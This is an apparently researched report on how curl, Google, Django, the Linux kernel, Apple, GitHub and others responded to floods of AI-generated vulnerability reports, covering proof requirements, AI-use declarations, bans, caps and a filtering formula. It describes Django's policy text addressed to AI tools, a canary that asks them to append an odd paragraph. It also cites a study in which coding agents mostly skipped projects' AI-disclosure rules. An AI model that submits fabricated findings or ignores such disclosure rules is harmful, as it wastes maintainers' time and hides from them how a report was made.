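Google had changed the rules two months earlier for its bounty programme covering the open-source software it publishes, such as the programming language Go. CSO Online (2026) quotes the company's announcement that some reward tiers would now require "higher-quality proof", such as a crash reproduced in OSS-Fuzz or a patch that the project had already merged. The quoted sentence does not ban AI-generated submissions, although CSO Online described the change as an end to them.

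OSS-Fuzz reproduction suits a proof requirement well because the crash has to happen on a system the reporter does not control. A merged patch instead means that a project's maintainers reviewed a change and accepted it, which a fabricated report is unlikely to achieve. But maintainers also merge harmless improvements, so a merged patch does not prove there was a vulnerability. Relying on one also moves some of the checking from Google's bounty team to the patch's reviewers.

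Both companies have since cut back their programmes, as Martin (2026), in *Google stopped paying for tails*, recounts.

Google made similar changes to its Chrome and Android bounty programs in spring 2026. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* quotes the company as prioritising "concrete proof that a bug exists" in Chrome reports, because AI had made long write-ups effortless. The best reports would now contain only a reproducer and whatever else Google needed to validate the bug and pass it to the right team. Google also planned special Chrome builds to help researchers reproduce difficult memory problems. For Android, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*, Google now concentrates on the parts of the Linux kernel that it maintains, and considers flaws in other parts only with concrete proof that an attacker could exploit them on Android or Google's devices.

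Under HackerOne's *Code of Conduct*, a report to any programme on the platform is closed as "not applicable" if it has no proof of concept, is not reproducible or relies solely on a video. According to Lee's *Navigating the AI Wave* (2026), HackerOne updated the code between April and June 2026 in response to a surge of AI-assisted reports that began in February. HackerOne's *Community Member Terms and Conditions* (2026), in effect since 11 May, make the code binding on everyone who signs up.

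On 10 March 2026, Bugcrowd, a competing platform, announced penalties for accounts that repeatedly submit invalid reports without checking them. The changes do not explicitly require a reproducer.

The Linux kernel has one of the strictest rules. Its guide lists a reproducer among the things that are "absolutely necessary" in any security report, and did so before it had a section on AI. The justification is that "if an issue cannot be reproduced, it is not exploitable", and so is not a security bug. That is reasonable if nobody could ever reproduce the problem, but one reporter's failure to reproduce it doesn't show that nobody can. The flaw may depend on rare timing, for example.

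Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, proposed the section on AI on 3 May 2026, and Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use* covered the new guidance later that month. The guidance is more cautious about reproducers. It says reporters should have their AI tool produce a reproducer and test it thoroughly, and if it doesn't work, or the tool can't make one, the report's validity "should be seriously questioned". Reporters should also ask the tool for a fix and test it, since many AI tools, in Tarreau's view, are better at writing code than at evaluating it. By September 2026 the guide also had instructions for AI assistants, which require a report to include "the reproducer or its status" and so seem to allow a report without a reproducer.

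Python's policy is the most lenient of these. Reporters should "ideally" include a script that reproduces the problem, so a report without one is still acceptable. But anyone who searches for vulnerabilities with a language model must check the facts before submitting, including whether the functions named in the model's output exist.

Some projects had such a rule before the large companies did. A July 2025 copy of the documentation for Django, a Python web framework, already has a policy section headed "Include a runnable proof of concept". Reporters must privately share a minimal Django project or piece of code, with instructions for setting it up and running it, and may not send screenshots of code. The current heading uses "working" instead of "runnable", but the requirement is the same.

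In 2024, Django began to document how its security team evaluates reports, after Boyce proposed it in *Emphasise user responsibility within "Reporting security issues" to detail invalid reports*. Boyce mentioned a reporter who had argued that a report was valid because "even ChatGPT" generated the insecure code. In June 2025, Django added a section on AI-assisted reports, which *Django Joins curl in Pushing Back on AI Slop Security Reports* (Gooding, 2025) attributes to Natalia Bidart, who helps maintain Django's security processes. Reporters who use AI must verify that the vulnerability is real and reproducible, and Django tells them to avoid fabricated code.

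As of October 2026, curl's policy does not require a working reproducer. Its security team investigates the claims in a report and accepts or rejects them, whether or not the reporter has sent one. curl asks reporters to prioritize vulnerabilities that they can reproduce on the latest release and in the current development code. The team can also ask for more evidence in individual cases, as it did when it requested a working patch for the HTTP/3 report. People who send curl private reports do so through HackerOne and have agreed to HackerOne's code, which demands a proof of concept, but curl's team decides what to do with each report.

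In May 2025, Stenberg responded to fabricated reports by announcing new rules, which Willison (2025) reproduced. Curl would ban anyone who sent a report that the team considered AI slop, and everyone else would have to say whether they had used AI. These rules did not require a reproducer either.

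## Requiring reporters to declare their use of AI

On 6 May 2025, two days after evilginx sent the HTTP/3 report, curl added a question to its HackerOne form: "Did you use an AI to find the problem or generate this submission?" In the post that Willison reproduced, Stenberg warned people who answered yes to expect a stream of follow-up questions testing for "actual intelligence".

When reporters declare that they used AI, triagers know to check first for the errors that language models tend to make, such as references to functions that do not exist. The declaration also gives triagers a reason to question the reporter before they spend hours on the code. Requiring it makes reporters answerable for what they send, since a person who denies using AI can't later blame the chatbot.

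In May 2025, Stenberg had yet to see a valid report made with AI help, so if a reporter had truthfully declared using AI, the team would have learned a lot about the report's likely validity. On 12 May, in *AI guidelines*, Stenberg (2025) asked curl's developers to comment on a written policy, which became part of curl's contribution guide. If reporters asked an AI tool to look for problems, the guide tells them to say so, check the tool's findings carefully and write the report themselves.

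### Why reporters stopped saying yes

In the talk that Brockmeier covered, Stenberg said the question worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting they had used AI. At curl's rate of about two reports a week, that may have taken only a couple of weeks.

Hasnain Lakhani, a software engineer at Databricks, had already wondered what Stenberg would do when people lied. Lakhani wrote in a comment that it "seems like an arms race", and later reposted the comment in *Curl Fights a Flood of AI-Generated Bug Reports From HackerOne*.

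The rules gave a reporter who had used AI little reason to be honest:

| The team's verdict | Reporter admits using AI | Reporter denies using AI |
|---|---|---|
| The report is genuine | Extra questions, then acceptance | Acceptance |
| The report is fabricated | Extra questions, then a ban | A ban |

Denying AI use was at least as good for the reporter in both cases. Admitting it would have been better only if curl had punished the lie itself, and if the punishment, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, had outweighed the bother of answering extra questions. But the team could rarely prove that someone had used AI, because a polished style is weak evidence.

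Accounts of the ban differ slightly. The summary of *Curl vs AI*, Open Source Security's podcast interview with Stenberg, describes immediate bans for people who sent AI-generated reports without saying so. Under that version, disclosing AI use would have offered some protection. But the announcement threatened everyone who sent what the team considered AI slop, and the contribution guide threatens anyone who sends a made-up report, so a reporter who read either would not have expected disclosure to help.

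The reporters most likely to declare that they had used AI were those who saw nothing wrong with it. Some sincerely believed the chatbot had found a flaw, and asking helped the team catch their mistakes. Others had checked their findings properly and got extra questions for being honest. Once people had begun to lie, a "no" was of very little use, because it could come from a careful researcher or from someone hiding their use of a chatbot, and the team had to check the report either way.

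Some projects try to make declaring AI use safer than hiding it. Deno, a program for running JavaScript, requires people who propose code changes to declare AI use and promises "no penalty for using AI tools". It rejects changes if it suspects that someone has hidden AI use. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026), a study of 281 AI policies from popular open-source projects, quotes this rule. The rule reverses the incentive at curl, but because suspicion is enough for a rejection, honest contributors whose writing looks artificial can have their changes rejected too.

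### Bans and public ridicule

Bans did not make up for the weakness of asking reporters whether they used AI. In July 2025 Stenberg called them "a rather toothless threat", since a banned user could open a new account and there seemed to be a thousand more people behind each one who left. A ban hurts someone more if they have spent years building a reputation on HackerOne, and some projects have tried to use reputation as an entry requirement.

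Curl also tried to deter bad reports by shaming the people who sent them. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes the project's warning to people who waste its time: "We will ban you and ridicule you in public". Curl publishes its reports, so anyone can read a fabricated one along with the sender's replies. Stenberg told an audience in February 2026 that public shaming had worked to some degree, but not well enough to stop the reports.

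Ridicule, like a ban, hurts a person who reports under a real name, possibly a beginner who trusted a chatbot, but barely affects someone behind a throwaway account. The project behind Ghostty, a terminal program, tries to make the penalty last longer by putting people who send bad AI-generated contributions on a public "denouncement list". The list blocks their future contributions, and other projects may use it, so a mistaken entry has wider consequences. Someone can still get around the list with a new account name. Of the 188 countermeasures that Hora and colleagues counted in projects' policies, 39 were bans or blocks and only three were public denunciations.

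Banning someone by mistake may be less risky for a project than it used to be. A maintainer who banned a skilled researcher in 2024 might never have heard about that person's next discovery. Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, quotes William Woodruff, who triages well over a dozen reports a week, arguing that a project can now ban a bad reporter and wait for someone with a better AI setup to report the same flaw. This is plausible for flaws that current models find easily, but waiting is riskier when only one person has noticed the flaw, and it doesn't help a reporter who was banned despite being right.

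### Translation and false accusations

Read literally, curl's question required a yes both from a person who asked a chatbot to invent a vulnerability and from a researcher who found a flaw by hand and had a model write it up in English. The difference matters because Liu and colleagues found no link between using AI to write a report and whether the bug was valid.

Curl's contribution guide deals with translation separately. It welcomes contributors who use translation services but suggests they mention it, because AI-based translation can leave a robotic tone and maintainers might "wrongly dismiss translated texts as AI slop". This makes reporters responsible for preventing a false accusation. It also doesn't help someone who learned formal English and has no tool to declare.

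*Re: Proposed "AI" policies* (Walton, 2025) quotes an alternative proposed by Rich Felker, who leads the C library musl. Felker asks reporters who are unsure of their English to write in a language they are comfortable with and add a short English note at the top. The maintainers can then choose a translation tool or a human adviser they trust. Felker would rather puzzle over a foreign language than debug errors that somebody else's AI tool added to the text.

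That protects the reporter's meaning, and maintainers can check the original if a translation looks wrong. But they have to do the translating, and they may find it hard to tell whether a technical term was translated correctly. The approach also works only if they trust their own tools more than the reporter's.

### Rules in other projects

Django requires more detail than curl did. Reporters who use AI must say which tools they used and what for, such as analysing the code, writing the description or writing the exploit. A researcher who used a model only to improve the English can say so, and the triager then knows that a person did the analysis. Django's team closes reports without replying if they look like unverified AI output, and may ban people who repeatedly send poor reports.

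Django's policy also has a section addressed to AI tools. It instructs the tool to give its name and version, describe its part in the work, and end the report with a short paragraph on the meaning of life "according to those who inspired the name 'Python'" (the comedy group Monty Python) and the tool's stance on P = NP, a famous problem in computer science. Django doesn't explain why, but the request is probably meant to expose people who let a tool read the policy and then forward its output unread. A reporter who reads the draft will delete the odd paragraph, so the request detects carelessness rather than AI use. It also fails if the tool never opens the policy.

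Felker's proposed rules for musl put more weight on checking. Anyone who uses an automated tool should either confirm that the bug is real before reporting it, or state that it is unconfirmed, name the tools and explain why it may be a bug. This makes honest but uncertain reports acceptable. Maintainers also learn when nobody has tested a claim, which helps more with triage than knowing that a model was involved.

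Most AI policies say little about vulnerability reports. Among the 281 policies that Hora and colleagues studied, 48.8% require people to declare AI use, 4.6% say people don't have to, and the rest do not address it. Only 31.3% give any guidance on using AI for issues, bugs or security. Policies that specify where to declare AI use usually name the description of a proposed code change. Only six of the 105 locations the researchers recorded were issue descriptions.

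Many rules are also vague about how much AI use has to be declared. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) gives the example of Oh My Zsh, a collection of command-line add-ons. The project asks contributors to mention AI tools if they used them "meaningfully", which honest people could interpret differently.

### How often people comply

Nobody seems to have measured how many vulnerability reporters answer such questions truthfully. The closest figures are for code changes. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (Li, Chase and colleagues, 2026) compares quantum computing projects with eight others whose submission forms all include a request to declare AI use. In the median project of those eight, 4.56% of the changes submitted between January and September 2026 included a declaration. The median for the quantum projects, where three of eleven forms include the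 request, was 0.43%.

Those rates look low given that 715 of 917 respondents (78%) in a survey by Li and colleagues said they used AI for quantum computing tasks. But the survey and the code changes do not cover the same people, and someone who uses AI at work may not use it for every change. Calculating a compliance rate would require knowing how many changes actually involved AI.

Some missing declarations are probably not lies. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) tested whether coding agents, AI systems that edit software largely on their own, follow the rules of the projects they work on. Without special guidance, they complied with policies on AI-assisted contributions only 15% of the time, the lowest rate for any type of policy. In 71.1% of runs the agent did not try to fetch the policy document, and more than half of the attempts returned no policy text, so the agent saw the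 rules in fewer than 15% of runs. Agents often left out the declaration even when the researchers gave them the rules directly.

These tests involved fixing bugs, not reporting vulnerabilities, but they show why Django's note to AI tools may often go unread. A person who hands the whole job to an agent may submit a report without a declaration and never learn that the project required one. A mandatory question on a form avoids that problem, but curl found that people can still answer falsely.

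### When every report involves AI

Even honest declarations of AI use would no longer help curl's team sort its reports. In October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that curl had received hundreds of vulnerability reports in the previous few months and that "every single one had AI involved to some extent". He judged this mostly from their language, length and detail, so he could have been wrong about a few. Most of the reports were accurate, and there had been almost no fabricated ones since the spring.

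If everyone should answer yes, the answer cannot separate good reports from bad ones. A team that treated yes as a warning sign would now give every report extra scrutiny, including those that describe real vulnerabilities. The declaration may still be useful as a record, or for deciding what to ask a particular reporter. But it could work as a filter only if few good reporters used AI and reporters declared their use honestly. Honest declaration broke down within weeks at curl, and by 2026 AI use was common among good reporters.

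Outright bans on AI-generated content face the same difficulty. Coopersmith passed on a notice in August 2026 that the security team of GNOME, a desktop environment for Linux, would stop forwarding vulnerability reports to projects that ban such content, because most of its reports now contained some. Those projects may therefore miss reports of real flaws.

### Short reports in the reporter's own words

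Curl now focuses more on how people communicate than on whether they use AI. Stenberg, posting as bagder, updated the HackerOne form to ask reporters to "present your case briefly and to the point" without having an AI pad it to hundreds of lines. Curl's current disclosure policy does not mention declaring AI use, although the contribution guide still requires it. The disclosure policy asks people to explain the problem briefly "in your own human voice" and to spend a few extra minutes making the message digestible.

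Reporters who explain a finding in their own words have to do some of the work that chatbots removed. They have to understand the claim well enough to explain it, and may notice in the process that it makes no sense. Stenberg's idea of a good report opens with a brief paragraph written by the human and then includes the full AI-written version.

Other projects have similar rules. Hora and colleagues found that 27.8% of policies forbid AI-written communication, twice as many as permit it. Bitcoin's developers say that anyone who opens an issue "should be able to describe the problem in your own words". But a model can also write a short, plain description, so maintainers can't reliably check who wrote it.

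Length is easier to check. Larson (2026), in *Respecting maintainer time should be in security policies*, suggests rules that do not mention AI at all:

- The first message has at most six sentences, plus an optional short script that demonstrates the problem.
- It does not give a severity rating.
- It does not say whether the behaviour is a vulnerability, which is for the maintainers to decide.

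A maintainer can see at a glance whether a report meets these limits and return one that doesn't with a standard reply, without having to accuse the reporter of using AI or prove it. The limits would also have removed most of the persuasive material from the HTTP/3 report, leaving the team with a short claim to check against the source code and perhaps a script to run.

The six-sentence limit reduces the time spent reading a fabricated report, but the maintainer still has to check the claim. It also goes against the habits of many professional researchers, who, as Larson acknowledges, put all their evidence in the first message to avoid a long exchange. Satiro's detailed report on the SOCKS5 flaw would have needed a second message. Larson suggests being lenient with people who seem to be acting in good faith.

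Django has since added a section called "Respecting maintainer time", which resembles Larson's proposal. A reporter's first message should contain a brief description, a minimal working reproducer, the versions tested and, if the reporter has one, a small patch. Django does not set a number of sentences, but it tells reporters to leave out severity scores, long background sections and multiple headings. An earlier copy of the policy has the AI declaration but not these rules, and the current policy has both.

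The Linux kernel's section on AI-assisted reports, which Tarreau wrote, doesn't require reporters to declare their use of AI either. Tarreau asks reporters to put a clear summary and the critical details first, and to describe only consequences they can verify. He also asks for plain text, because kernel developers discuss reports by quoting them in email, where formatting marks get in the way. He tells reporters to configure their tools to produce "concise, human-style reports", so the text has to be easy to use but doesn't have to be written by a human.

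The Linux kernel developers hold reporters accountable by requiring anyone who contacts the security team to be available to explain the findings and run more tests. They may abandon a report if its sender cannot discuss it effectively. This requirement applies whether or not the reporter used AI, so it does not depend on reporters being honest about their tools. It does take up developers' time, because someone has to ask the questions and judge the replies.

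Asking reporters to be brief has not worked very well at curl so far. Stenberg complained in October 2026 that every report was now hundreds of lines long and often repetitive.

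## Ending rewards and limiting who may submit

Even when a programme has rules about evidence, AI use and length, somebody still has to open each report. Programmes have also tried to reduce how many reports they receive by changing what people can gain from a report or who may send one. These measures don't require anyone to judge individual reports, so they save time even when fabricated reports are very convincing. But most of them also keep out or delay some accurate reports.

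### How the measures work

| Measure | Intended effect | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No reward | Guessing stops paying | Some people want public credit, or sincerely believe a chatbot's claim |
| Reputation threshold | People need a record of valid reports | A skilled newcomer has no record |
| Minimum account age | A banned person has to wait before returning | People can create accounts in advance |
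| Cap on reports | Each person sends the best findings first | A productive researcher soon reaches the limit |
| Refundable fee | A false report costs its sender money | Honest reporters risk money too |
| Temporary closure | The team can rest or catch up | Accurate reports have to wait |

A reward can make careless guessing worthwhile. Suppose one unchecked report in a hundred is right and earns $500, roughly what a Low flaw in curl brought in late 2024. Each report then earns $5 on average, which is decent pay for a minute's work with a chatbot, whereas without a bounty it would earn nothing. Curl gave a similar reason in its notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* (2026), saying it had learned "the hard way" that the prospect of money tempted some people to invent flaws.

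Rewards also attract people who find real flaws. Before Apple limited submissions in 2026, it had cut its reward for a full bypass of macOS's privacy controls from $30,500 to $5,000. The researcher Csaba Fitzl warned, according to 9to5Mac, that fewer people would study the Mac and that those who found an exploit would be more likely to sell it on the black market. At curl, five people had earned 44 of the first 69 rewards, so a project can lose a lot if a few such people stop looking.

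Reputation thresholds make bans harder to evade, because a new account has no record. HackerOne gives researchers a score called Signal, which reflects the quality of their past reports. Node.js began requiring a Signal of at least 1.0 in early 2026. It had received over 30 reports between 15 December and 15 January, and in its announcement, *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026), it complained specifically about low-quality ones.

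At first, Node.js let people without a score send a limited number of reports. This gave newcomers a way in, but anyone could get a few more tries by opening a new account. On 19 February, Node.js stopped accepting HackerOne reports from researchers without a score and told them to contact its security release stewards on Slack instead.

A good record doesn't guarantee a good report, either: the sender of curl's false WebSocket report had one.

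Caps and closures apply equally to accurate and fabricated reports, so they make more sense as a way to limit a team's workload than as a way to filter out false reports. A programme may need them even if every report it receives is accurate.

### The argument over entry fees

In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg considered a suggestion that curl charge people to submit a report and refund the fee if the report was good. He accepted that this would probably greatly reduce the flood of reports, but he thought it hostile for an open-source project that wants to be as open as possible. Neither curl nor HackerOne had a system for collecting such fees, and he expected managing the money to be painful.

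The case for a fee is that it would restore some of the deterrent that chatbots removed by making reports easy to write, and that mostly people who are wrong would pay it. Someone who has seen curl crash takes little risk by paying a deposit, while someone who forwards unchecked output loses money on most reports. A fee also discourages throwaway accounts, because each new account has to pay.

A fee would prevent less guessing when the reward is larger. If the fee is F and the reward is R, a guess pays off on average only when its chance of being right is above F/(F + R). With a $50 fee, that threshold is 9% for a $500 reward but only 2% for a $2,500 reward. A programme that pays well would therefore need a much larger fee, which some honest reporters could not afford. Someone who trusts a chatbot completely would also pay the fee, expecting a refund, but might not pay again after losing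 it.

The project would also have to decide what to do about reports that are accurate but do not describe a vulnerability. By autumn 2024, 19% of curl's reports had turned out to be ordinary bugs. If curl kept the fee for these, it would be charging people for accurate bug reports, but if it refunded the fee, a sender could get the money back by finding any small fault. The fee is even harder to justify now that curl pays nothing, because reporters would be risking money to help a project for free.

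### Curl's changes in 2026

In January 2026, curl's bounty programme received seven reports within sixteen hours. In an email quoted by ITPro (2026), Stenberg said the team had found some genuine bugs among them but no vulnerability, and had already counted twenty reports that year. By ending the bounty, he wanted to remove the incentive to send poor reports and reduce the load on the team. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* reported that Joshua Rogers, who is known for finding bugs with AI, supported the decision.

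Curl ended its bounty on 31 January. It also stopped helping researchers claim rewards from others for flaws in curl, since an outside fund could have preserved the incentive to submit reports. It moved its private reports from HackerOne to GitHub, where it keeps its code, at the same time.

The move lasted a month. Curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards, and Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, called the switch a mistake. He listed fifteen problems with GitHub's system, several of which made fabricated reports harder to deal with:

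- The team couldn't publish a rejected report, so outsiders would no longer see what people were sending.
- It couldn't label reports, for example as AI slop, and so couldn't easily count them.
- It had no way to discuss a suspicious sender privately within a report, and no direct button there for blocking the person.

GitHub also emailed the full text of each report to the team, with no way to turn this off, and email can leak. The curl team couldn't enter its own CVE numbers in GitHub's form. Stenberg thought handling everything by email would be no better, because the team would lose track of open cases and find it hard to use a reporter's reputation. He wanted a system that could limit how often people submit and require accounts to be a certain age. Reports had fallen substantially after the bounty ended, but he couldn't tell how much of the drop was due to the move, which may have left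 some senders unsure where to submit.

By June the team was exhausted again, though fabrication was no longer the main problem. On 15 June, *curl summer of bliss* (Stenberg, 2026) announced that curl would accept no vulnerability reports in July, after about four months of "huge pressure". The HackerOne form was due to close on 1 July and reopen on 3 August. The public bug tracker stayed open, and companies with paid support contracts kept their normal service. Anyone else with an emergency would have to wait. Curl also postponed its next release by two weeks, to 2 September, to leave time for reports that had piled up.

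Stenberg (2026) writes in *What the bliss taught us* that the maintainers felt relieved within days of the closure and returned to features, documentation and parts of the code they had neglected. He remembered only one report, which came to his private email address and which he ignored. The CVE Program's rules require organisations such as curl to respond to some critical vulnerabilities within 72 hours, but no such case came up. If one had, he expected that the organisation above curl in the CVE system would have assigned the CVE number.

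No company bought a support contract to get around the closure, which Stenberg took as a sign that commercial users were not worried. Some may not have heard about it. When curl reopened, he didn't yet know whether attackers had benefited, though he said he would be surprised if they had. A closure also only postpones reports, and he warned that a backlog could arrive all at once, with more duplicates than usual.

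In October 2026, reports to curl rose to about ten a day for several days, compared with about two a week in early 2025. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, wrote that he had spent most of the week sorting, fixing and dismissing them, and that curl had thirteen confirmed vulnerabilities waiting. The team decided to stop handling less serious flaws in private.

Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report Low and Medium flaws as public issues on GitHub and only High and Critical ones on HackerOne. Researchers who are unsure can still ask on HackerOne. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that more than 90% of submissions in recent years quickly turned out to be below High, so the change affects most of the team's work. *Scrutinize our assessments* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the procedure. A maintainer first tags an issue "vuln:ASSESS",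 and anyone may then comment on whether it is a vulnerability. The team replaces the tag with "vuln:NONE" if it decides the issue is just a bug, or with a severity tag such as "vuln:LOW" if it confirms a vulnerability.

Unlike the July closure, this policy lets more people take part. Stenberg did not expect each report to take less work, but he hoped that volunteers would share the work. He also hoped for better fixes. Whenever curl announced a set of vulnerabilities, researchers fed the fixes to AI models to look for similar mistakes in nearby code, and he wanted them to do this before the release.

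The drawback is that attackers can read about a flaw before users have a repaired version. Stenberg saw no way to avoid this, and the team kept serious flaws private to limit the damage. Some people worried that a researcher might post a serious flaw publicly by mistake, but Stenberg considered this unlikely because reporters almost never understate a problem. The team had also discussed dismissing all flaws rated Low. It rejected the idea because if curl refused to give a flaw a CVE number, someone else could assign one through the CVE Program's appeals process.

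By 14 November curl had received more than 50 public reports. The AI company Anthropic had also sent 45 findings from a programme that scans important open-source projects. At that point the team considered five of the 45 to be vulnerabilities and most of the others ordinary bugs, as Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026*, reported. The following week brought only eight reports, none of which the team confirmed. Rejecting a report as a vulnerability had become easier, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] November 21, 2026*, because a report already in the public tracker can stay there as a normal bug.

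The workload remained high into December. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] December 5, 2026*, counted 19 vulnerabilities to announce with the next release and postponed work on another 25 findings from Anthropic until after it. People now make many proposed code changes with AI, and curl has also limited each contributor to two open proposals at a time, whether or not AI was involved.

### What other programmes changed, and why

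Other programmes have given different reasons for cutting back. Some complained mainly about invalid reports, and others about receiving more reports, including valid ones, than they could handle.

| Programme | Change in 2026 | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Log4j | A maintainer limits the time he spends on reports, from early in the year | Invalid reports |
| Internet Bug Bounty | No new submissions from 27 March | More findings than projects can fix |
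| Apple | Cap on open reports from June | Volume, with a separate complaint about unchecked AI reports |
| GitHub | Lower public rewards and a reputation threshold from 27 July | Low-effort reports and a growing queue |
| Google's open-source programme | No new reports of product vulnerabilities from 1 October | Invalid reports |

Log4j is a widely used Java library for recording what a program does. Its bounty programme on YesWeHack, which also covers two related libraries, received 32 reports between July 2024 and November 2025. Those reports led to three published vulnerabilities. The programme then received 50 reports in the three months to February 2026, about nine times the earlier monthly rate. In *Addressing AI-slop in security reports*, the maintainer Piotr Karwasz (ppkarwasz, 2026) called this effectively a denial-of-service attack. He described the recent reports as overwhelmingly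 AI-generated and estimated that perhaps one in twenty identified even a minor real problem.

Karwasz planned to spend at most 20% of his Log4j time on these reports. He proposed quickly sorting them into "serious" and "questionable", with questionable ones possibly waiting weeks or months. This lets everyone keep submitting reports, but a quick sort relies on first impressions, which can delay valid reports and prioritize bad ones.

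The Log4j bounty continued, and YesWeHack's *Apache Log4j* advertises up to €10,000 for a Critical flaw. Karwasz's later article, *Lessons from Log4Shell*, gives a total of 140 reports and ten CVEs since July 2024. Two active maintainers did most of the work on Log4j.

The Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid for reports of flaws in curl, stopped accepting submissions on 27 March. In the notice, HackerOne (2026) explained that AI was helping people find flaws faster than open-source projects could fix them, but did not mention invalid reports. The fund had some protection from those because it paid only after a project had confirmed, fixed and announced a flaw. Fabricated reports therefore took up maintainers' time before they could reach the fund.

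HackerOne promised to review and pay existing submissions "without disruption". But *HackerOne takes an axe to its bug bounty rewards* (Lyons, 2026) reported in May that a researcher who had filed months earlier received the new, lower rate. The reward for a Medium flaw had fallen from $1,843 to $297, a cut of 84%.

Several smaller programmes closed too, again for different reasons. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, complained of generic AI reports in an April email that ph00lt0 (2026) published in *Nextcloud stops bug bounty program due to increase of low-effort AI-generated reports*. The makers of TYPO3, a system for managing websites, ended their programme partly because they had spent the whole 2026 budget, according to TYPO3 (2026). This suggests they were receiving valid reports, since invalid ones normally earn nothing. ZCG, a body that funds work on the cryptocurrency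 Zcash, said its programme had helped resolve important problems, and that it was beginning to see the same pattern as curl.

In June, Apple capped how many bug reports a researcher can have open at once, though the public learned of the cap only in August, from the *Financial Times*. Apple has not disclosed the number, according to Ticong (2026), *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings*. Researchers who reach the cap reportedly have to wait 30 days or request a higher limit. 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings* quotes a statement in which Apple blamed the growing volume of AI-generated submissions but did not call them false.

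Apple complains in the rules of its bounty programme that many alarming reports come from language models without the required proof or human checking. If someone repeatedly sends ineligible reports, Apple may stop processing their reports for 180 days, and after more than two such pauses it may remove them permanently. During a pause, Apple still accepts a report that clearly demonstrates the problem, for instance by retrieving a "Target Flag", a marker in Apple's software that shows an attack has succeeded.

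Apple's published statements mention no such exception to the cap, which stopped at least one company with real findings. Bynario, a seven-person start-up, used ChatGPT to find more than 50 macOS bugs in three weeks. According to MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026), the company reached the limit after five reports in 2026 and couldn't submit an exploit that might give an attacker unrestricted access to a Mac. Apple contacted Bynario after the newspaper's enquiries.

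A low cap can delay a researcher who has found many bugs. Apple says it resolves most reports within 90 days. If the cap were five reports at a time, 50 bugs would take ten rounds, or as long as two and a half years, unless Apple raised the cap. 9to5Mac objected that attackers have no cap. That is true, but Apple relies mainly on people to check reports, so without a cap an urgent report could sit unread in a longer queue.

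GitHub announced its changes in July, two months after it began to demand a working proof of concept. GitHub (2026) said it wanted to cut low-effort and AI-generated reports, but also mentioned new researchers and faster work by established ones. It split the programme in two:

| Severity | Public programme | Invitation-only programme |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
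| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

GitHub's public rewards are at most half what they were, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). To qualify for the higher VIP rewards, a researcher needs one Critical finding, two High, four Medium or seven Low. Those criteria count only successes, so on their own they wouldn't exclude someone who also sent dozens of bad reports. A separate Signal requirement is supposed to address that. People below the Signal threshold get up to four initial submissions, an allowance like the one Node had withdrawn.

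A company can lower individual rewards without spending less overall. SecurityWeek (2026) reported that Google reduced some Chrome rewards in spring 2026 but expected to pay out more in total than its record $17.1 million in 2025.

On 1 October, Google's open-source programme stopped accepting reports of vulnerabilities in the products it covers, about six months after Google began demanding better proof for some rewards. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, quotes Google as attributing the decision to a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". Google did not say how many of the invalid reports were fabricated and how many described real but harmless behaviour.

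The pause does not affect earlier reports or those about the supply chain (the systems that build and deliver the software). Google suggested that researchers try its other bounty programmes or its Patch Rewards Program, which pays for security improvements instead of reports. *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) describes the programme as suspended until 2027, but Google has promised only an update in the first quarter of that year.

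## How well the demands filtered out fabricated reports

GitHub and Google both began demanding better proof in spring 2026, and both had cut back their programmes by October. That doesn't mean the demands failed, because a rule can keep out most fabricated reports and still leave a team with more work than it can do. Three numbers determine how well a proof requirement works as a filter:

- b, the base rate, is the share of incoming reports that are genuine.
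- s is the share of genuine reports that meet the requirement.
- f is the share of false reports that meet it.

Among the reports that get through, the genuine share is

bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

Suppose a project receives 1,000 reports, of which 50 are genuine, about the same proportion as at curl in 2025. If 80% of the genuine reports and 10% of the false ones meet the requirement, the team has 40 genuine and 95 false reports left to examine. That is less than a seventh of the original number, and the genuine share has risen from 5% to about 30%. But the team has also turned away ten of the 50 reports of real vulnerabilities.

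Now suppose the project accepts pasted crash output without running anything, and half of the false reports get through. The team then has 40 genuine reports and 475 false ones, so only 8% are genuine, and the project has still lost the same ten vulnerabilities.

These pass rates are made up, but the SQLite advisories from July 2026 show how much running the code can matter. A rule that required only an attached reproducer would have let through all six that JFrog found to be harmless.

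The same filter gives very different results depending on the reports it receives. Across its whole platform, HackerOne confirmed about 25% of findings as exploitable, a rate that held steady while submissions grew by 76% in the year to March 2026. SecurityBrief reported a 49% success rate for "hackbots", AI agents that search for flaws and submit reports on their own. The table applies the formula to these base rates, with s held at 80%.

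| Genuine share before filtering | After, if 10% of false reports pass | After, if 50% pass |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (curl in 2025) | 30% | 8% |
| 15% (curl in earlier years) | 59% | 22% |
| 25% (HackerOne as a whole) | 73% | 35% |
| 49% (hackbots) | 88% | 61% |

Even an imperfect filter could have undone the fall in the share of genuine reports at curl. Stopping three in four false reports would have raised that share from 5% to 14%.

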